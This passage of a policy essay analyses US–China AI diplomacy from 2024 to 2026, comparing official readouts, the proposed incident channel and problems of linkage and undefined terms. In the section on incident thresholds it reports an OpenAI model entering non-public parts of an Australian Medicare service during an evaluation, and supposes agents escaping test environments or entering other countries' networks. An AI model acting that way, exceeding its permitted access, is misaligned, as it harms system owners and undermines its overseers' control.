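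The usual reply is that vague agreements have led to specific ones in other fields. Siddiqui and colleagues point to nuclear safety, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War, and argue that such cooperation usually starts with talks to find shared interests. The ozone layer is a clearer case. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised "appropriate measures" to protect it but did not commit to cutting any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century.

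The United States and China have done something similar themselves, without needing identical duties or reasons. In June 2013, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. In 2016, their governments joined a worldwide agreement that set percentage cuts by date and gave China more time than the United States.

These successes don't show that vague language usually produces results, because people remember the declarations that did and forget the others. The chemicals were also easy to count, and few companies made them. A promise Obama and Xi made in 2015 is a more discouraging precedent. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. That was more specific than anything the two countries have agreed on AI misuse,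 but compliance depended on who had ordered a theft and why, which outsiders could seldom prove. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and Beijing denied it.

The reply also leaves open where governments should turn general language into firm commitments. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* draws on experience from other fields too, but uses it to argue for a UN-centred framework, which the Trump administration would reject.

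The two governments have already moved from general to more specific language on AI once, between the agreement to talk at Woodside and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They could do the same for incident warning if they described an incident by what happened, such as an agent entering a computer network without permission. A joint promise to prevent "misuse" would be more like the 2015 promise on cyber theft, because they would first have to agree on whose purposes were bad.

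## How the mismatch limits what can be agreed

Both governments have published their own accounts of the same AI talks or agreements three times: after the Geneva round in May 2024, after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, and around the Shenzhen meeting that November. Comparing these accounts shows how much each side left out when the two managed to agree.

### Two accounts of Geneva

The White House published the American account of the Geneva talks as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, published the Chinese account in English as *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

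| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the talks | AI "risk and safety" | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of concern" |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries, which depends on safe systems | Social and economic development |
| International rules | More global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework and standards, with the UN as "main channel" |
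| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
| Joint conclusions | None | AI brings opportunities and risks, and both sides will carry out what their presidents agreed |
| Reason to keep talking | "Responsibly managing competition" | The presidents' agreement |

The delegations in Geneva were closest on the benefits of AI, which neither side disputed, and furthest apart in their complaints. The Americans accused China of misusing AI, while the Chinese accused the United States of blocking China's access to AI technology. Fully resolving one complaint would have done nothing to resolve the other.

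The American complaint was also too vague to act on. An Associated Press report in The Independent noted that Watson did not specify what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. That is plausible, but Beijing could hardly promise to stop something Washington had not publicly described.

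Only the Chinese government recorded any joint conclusions, and they contained no new commitments. Geopolitechs, which translated a fuller version from the Chinese foreign ministry, saw very limited consensus and no material outcome.

### One text with two names

In September 2026 the two governments published almost the same three sentences on AI. The table compares the American text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

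| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
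| Use of the name "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | Not mentioned |

The wording is so close that officials must have worked from a common draft. The shared text omits everything that had divided the Geneva readouts, including misuse, American restrictions and the UN. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover all of them. A Chinese official could raise chip controls under it, and an American could raise Chinese hacking, without either having accepted the other's subject. The governments reached agreement by leaving out their framings, and promised only to talk and to set up a channel.

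Trump wants American documents to use "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese government kept "AI" in both its September list and its account of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi may have told Trump privately that he did not object to the name, but there is no public sign that China has adopted it.

The difference in names matters mainly because not everyone knows that both mean AI in general. Newsroom America, which closely followed the US Treasury's text of Bessent's November speech, described the channel as one for serious incidents involving a country's models. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* described the same passage as being about the most powerful systems. In English, "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people, so the second reading is an easy mistake. A duty officer who made it might not report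 a small, cheap model that had got into a hospital's network.

### Bessent's longer list

The two governments had already agreed to the incident channel. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported.

EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary did not list Bessent's specific areas of work. Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting has one sentence on AI, which covers human control, close to one of his three items. It does not mention testing or the channel, although the two governments had announced the channel together less than two months before.

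Beijing may have left out the exchange on safety testing just to keep its readout short. It has supported such exchanges elsewhere, including in its 2025 action plan, so the omission is weak evidence that it opposes them. But the omission leaves Bessent with no Chinese text to cite if the exchange never takes place.

The American agenda had already narrowed by the time of the September text. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful models. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the New York talks that American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The September text mentions neither non-state actors nor laboratories.

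Some of this shrinkage is ordinary bargaining. The rest is tied to how each government frames AI risk, through issue linkage, undefined terms, mismatched ministries, and subjects that one side refuses to list.

### Issue linkage

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. Suppose, using invented values, that a warning channel is worth 3 to the United States and 2 to China, easing chip controls is worth −8 to the United States and 6 to China, and no deal is worth 0 to both. Linking the two would block a deal, because the package is worth −5 to the United States, even though both countries would gain from the channel alone.

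| Deal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Channel alone | 3 | 2 |
| Chip relief alone | −8 | 6 |
| Channel and chip relief together | 3 − 8 = −5 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

Washington rejects the package because it would lose 5. Both governments gain from the channel alone, so they should agree to it. But China might hold out for the package, which is worth 8 to it, rather than accept the channel now, which is worth 2. If p is the chance that Washington eventually gives in, and China gets nothing if it does not, holding out is worth 8p to China. That is more than 2 only if p is above 25%.

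The 25% figure holds only if China loses the channel when its demand fails. If it could still accept the channel afterwards, with no loss from the delay, holding out would be worth 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p, which is more than 2 for any chance of success above zero. A government that wants to discourage linkage therefore has to refuse the larger demand and also ensure that the other side loses something by waiting, for example by tying the smaller deal to a summit.

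American officials have done some of both. US Trade Representative Greer publicly excluded chip controls in New York, which should have lowered China's estimate of p, and Xi was due at the White House four days after the talks. But Trump's approval of H200 sales the previous December had shown that the controls could be loosened.

Bessent has since suggested that Chinese companies want American chips less than assumed in the model. The H200 is still the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC after Shenzhen that there had been a "paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own chips. If relief were worth only 2 to China, the package would be worth 4, and China would need a 50% chance of success to justify holding out. But weak demand for the H200 does not show that Chinese companies would turn down a more advanced chip.

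On 21 September Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the American proposal for alerts, but by the 26th it had announced the channel without getting any relief on chips. It may have received something else in return. The same Chinese list includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of earlier trade arrangements, and the officials who negotiated those had also handled AI. But the list does not make any item conditional on another.

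Because the two governments define AI risk differently, they can disagree about whether a demand counts as linkage. Washington sees chips as a separate subject that Beijing wants to attach to safety. But Beijing treats being denied technology as one of the risks of AI, so a Chinese official who raises chips in an AI dialogue can claim to be keeping to the agenda. Each side will then think the other is obstructing the talks.

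Linkage can also make agreement possible. Suppose China could offer a steady supply of rare earths that would benefit the United States by 9 and set China back by 3. Swapping them for chip relief would leave the United States ahead by 1 and China by 3, even though neither would make its own concession alone. The truce of November 2025 worked roughly like this, with each government suspending some of its export controls. Linkage harms the AI talks most when Washington refuses to trade its chip controls for anything, because then no Chinese offer is large enough.

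### Undefined terms

An undefined term can help presidents reach an agreement but then prevent their officials from carrying it out. This was a problem with "misuse" at Geneva and is now a problem with "incident". Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Negotiators have a reason to leave such terms undefined, since defining them reopens the argument that the vague wording avoided.

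The two governments could avoid this problem by starting with risks that neither suspects the other of causing. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a proposal to organise the dialogue around the three groups of risks in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. The talks would begin with non-state actors, particularly those who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent asked for much the same in May. The proposal would drop the American complaint about misuse by the Chinese state, which Washington no longer includes in its published accounts of the talks.

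But "non-state actor" also needs a definition. American officials often accuse Chinese hackers of working for the state while posing as private criminals, which Beijing denies. The proposal would work well against a terrorist group but badly against a hacking company with government customers.

### Mismatched ministries

Officials can usually commit only the institutions they work for, so the choice of delegates limits what a meeting can settle. The two Geneva readouts name the same Chinese agencies and, together with the American list, give a fairly complete picture of who attended.

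| Responsibility | American delegation | Chinese delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating foreign policy | National Security Council | Office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| AI rules and technical standards | Commerce Department | Cyberspace Administration; science and industry ministries |
| Economic planning | None listed | National Development and Reform Commission |
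| Export controls | Commerce Department | None listed |
| Armed forces | None listed | None listed |

China complained about US export controls at Geneva. The American department that runs those controls attended, but under instructions not to negotiate over them. China's commerce ministry, which administers China's own controls, was not listed as attending. Neither side listed any defence officials, so the delegations were poorly placed to settle anything about military AI.

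The leaders of the two delegations also had different jobs. Geopolitechs observes that the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, with the agencies that handle AI in supporting roles. It infers that China saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had seen climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If so, a calm conversation with no technical result would have been a reasonable success for a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, but would have achieved very little for an official sent to discuss dangerous models.

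The lead negotiators are better matched in 2026, since Bessent and He Lifeng both handle economic relations. But neither man's staff tests AI models or investigates cyberattacks. If an American laboratory discovered that its AI agents had entered a Chinese network, the first US officials to understand the problem would probably be at CAISI or the cybersecurity agency CISA. Their Chinese counterparts would be at the Cyberspace Administration or the security ministries. A warning sent through both countries' economic officials would arrive late and might be garbled.

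China's September list has a separate item under which the armed forces are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a military AI system malfunctioned near Taiwan, both that memorandum and the AI channel could apply. Officers might wait for officials to use the AI channel, while those officials assumed that the officers were already talking.

### Subjects one side refuses to list

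Washington has made the clearest exclusions. It has kept chip controls out of the talks and limited where the dialogue can lead. After the summit, Kratsios wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". The talks therefore exclude both the subject Beijing complains about most and the forum it prefers.

The Yeshiva World reported that Bessent also avoided any commitment to slow AI development. In a CBS interview broadcast two days before the speech, Trump said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. China has binding rules on generative AI. Trump's claim would be more defensible if he meant limits on how fast companies may build frontier models, because Beijing has not proposed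 any.

China has been less explicit about what it will not discuss. It tends to leave subjects out of its summaries, as it did with model testing, so American officials have to guess whether Beijing rejects a missing subject, has not decided on it, or thought it too minor to include.

Leaving some topics out protects the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, access to American models, and policy on open-source models. Washington would give up more by excluding open-source policy than by excluding chips, because open weights are its main worry about Chinese models. Engineers could still discuss how criminals use open-source models, but not whether a developer should release them.

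### Agreeing without agreeing on the reasons

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. His examples include protecting endangered species. People can support the same law because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope a rare plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who often agree on a verdict while disagreeing about legal theory.

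The idea fits the US–China talks well, because neither government is likely to persuade the other about sovereignty or technology denial. In practice, it suggests proposing an act without giving a justification, as the September text does. Washington can treat the incident channel as protection against runaway agents and misunderstandings, without global rules, while Beijing can treat it as part of a stable relationship between equals and a contribution to wider governance.

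This works only if both sides have agreed on the same act. Sunstein distinguished agreement on a particular outcome from agreement on an abstract principle whose meaning is unsettled, such as a constitutional promise of equality. The agreement that a channel should exist seems closer to an abstract principle. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes reported, the governments had still not published which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning.

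American officials have described the threshold for alerts in two ways. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that in New York they proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The published September text contains neither condition. The table applies both conditions to some possible events.

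| Event | Threat to national security? | Serious incident involving a country's own model? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent enters restricted parts of a Chinese statistics website but reads no personal records | Probably not | Probably |
| An agent escapes its test environment but stays on its developer's computers | Unclear | Probably |
| Criminals in a third country use a downloaded Chinese model to cut off an American city's power | Yes | Unclear, since nobody in China is running the model |
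| A fake video made with an American model causes unrest in a Chinese city | Yes for Beijing, doubtful for Washington | The governments would probably disagree about "serious" |

The first event closely resembles a real one. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that individual records were involved. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. If the website had been Chinese, the incident channel would have been no use during those months unless OpenAI had told the US government. Prompt warnings between governments depend on companies reporting incidents promptly, and the September text does not mention companies.

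The governments' reasons for wanting the channel matter again with the fake video. Once a Chinese official reports it, someone in Washington has to decide whether it counts as an incident, and an agreement that omits those reasons gives that person little help.

The Cold War offers some encouragement. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, their memorandum specified the equipment and cable route but did not define an emergency. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised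 or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

That clause described an event, so the parties did not have to agree on which country was to blame for the arms race. A similar clause on agents that enter another country's computer systems without permission would be harder to apply, because a network intrusion, unlike a nuclear explosion, can go unnoticed for months. It would still settle the case of the fake video, because no agent entered any system.

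Even a well-defined channel would deal only with harm that had already begun. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's exchange on testing is a step in that direction. Without shared reasons, the two governments would find it much harder to agree on a duty to test, because they would have to decide which results should stop a release.

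### Whether interests matter more than framings

Many people who follow these talks would say that better definitions would change very little, because the two governments understand each other well enough but are competing for the same lead and do not trust each other. Bessent has said much the same. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him telling an event in September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI. After Shenzhen he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Trump told Fox News in May that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

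The invented example supports this view, since the package fails because the United States loses 8 from chip relief, whatever either side calls it. The record also supports it. Between 2024 and 2026, Washington changed presidents and rewrote its list of AI risks, but both times it kept chip controls, the most important American limit, out of the talks. The two governments also agreed on a channel without having made progress on defining terms, after Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face had given both new reasons to worry.

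Shared definitions would not remove the distrust between the two countries either. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the two militaries already had a telephone link, and both understood its purpose. Beijing still declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers, later explaining that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings expects distrust to hinder even limited exchanges of technical information.

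The objection is weaker on where the 8 comes from. If Washington worried only about chips in Chinese weapons, it could sell many chips for civilian use with little loss to itself. Chip relief might then count as a loss of 2 instead of 8, and the package would pass, with a gain of 1 for the United States. The loss is so large because the administration counts China getting ahead as a danger in its own right. That is a framing, but it suits American companies and may have become popular for that reason, so interests and framings are hard to separate in practice.

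Small matters make it easier to tell whether competition for the lead or the mismatch in definitions is limiting agreement. Neither government would lose much by naming an office to receive warnings, or by agreeing that an AI agent in the other country's power grid is an incident. Competition therefore does not explain why they had published neither a contact office nor a threshold for incidents by mid-November. Slow bureaucracy might, since less than two months had passed. But the mismatch may also have delayed the threshold, because setting one would require each government to put in writing what it counts as harm.
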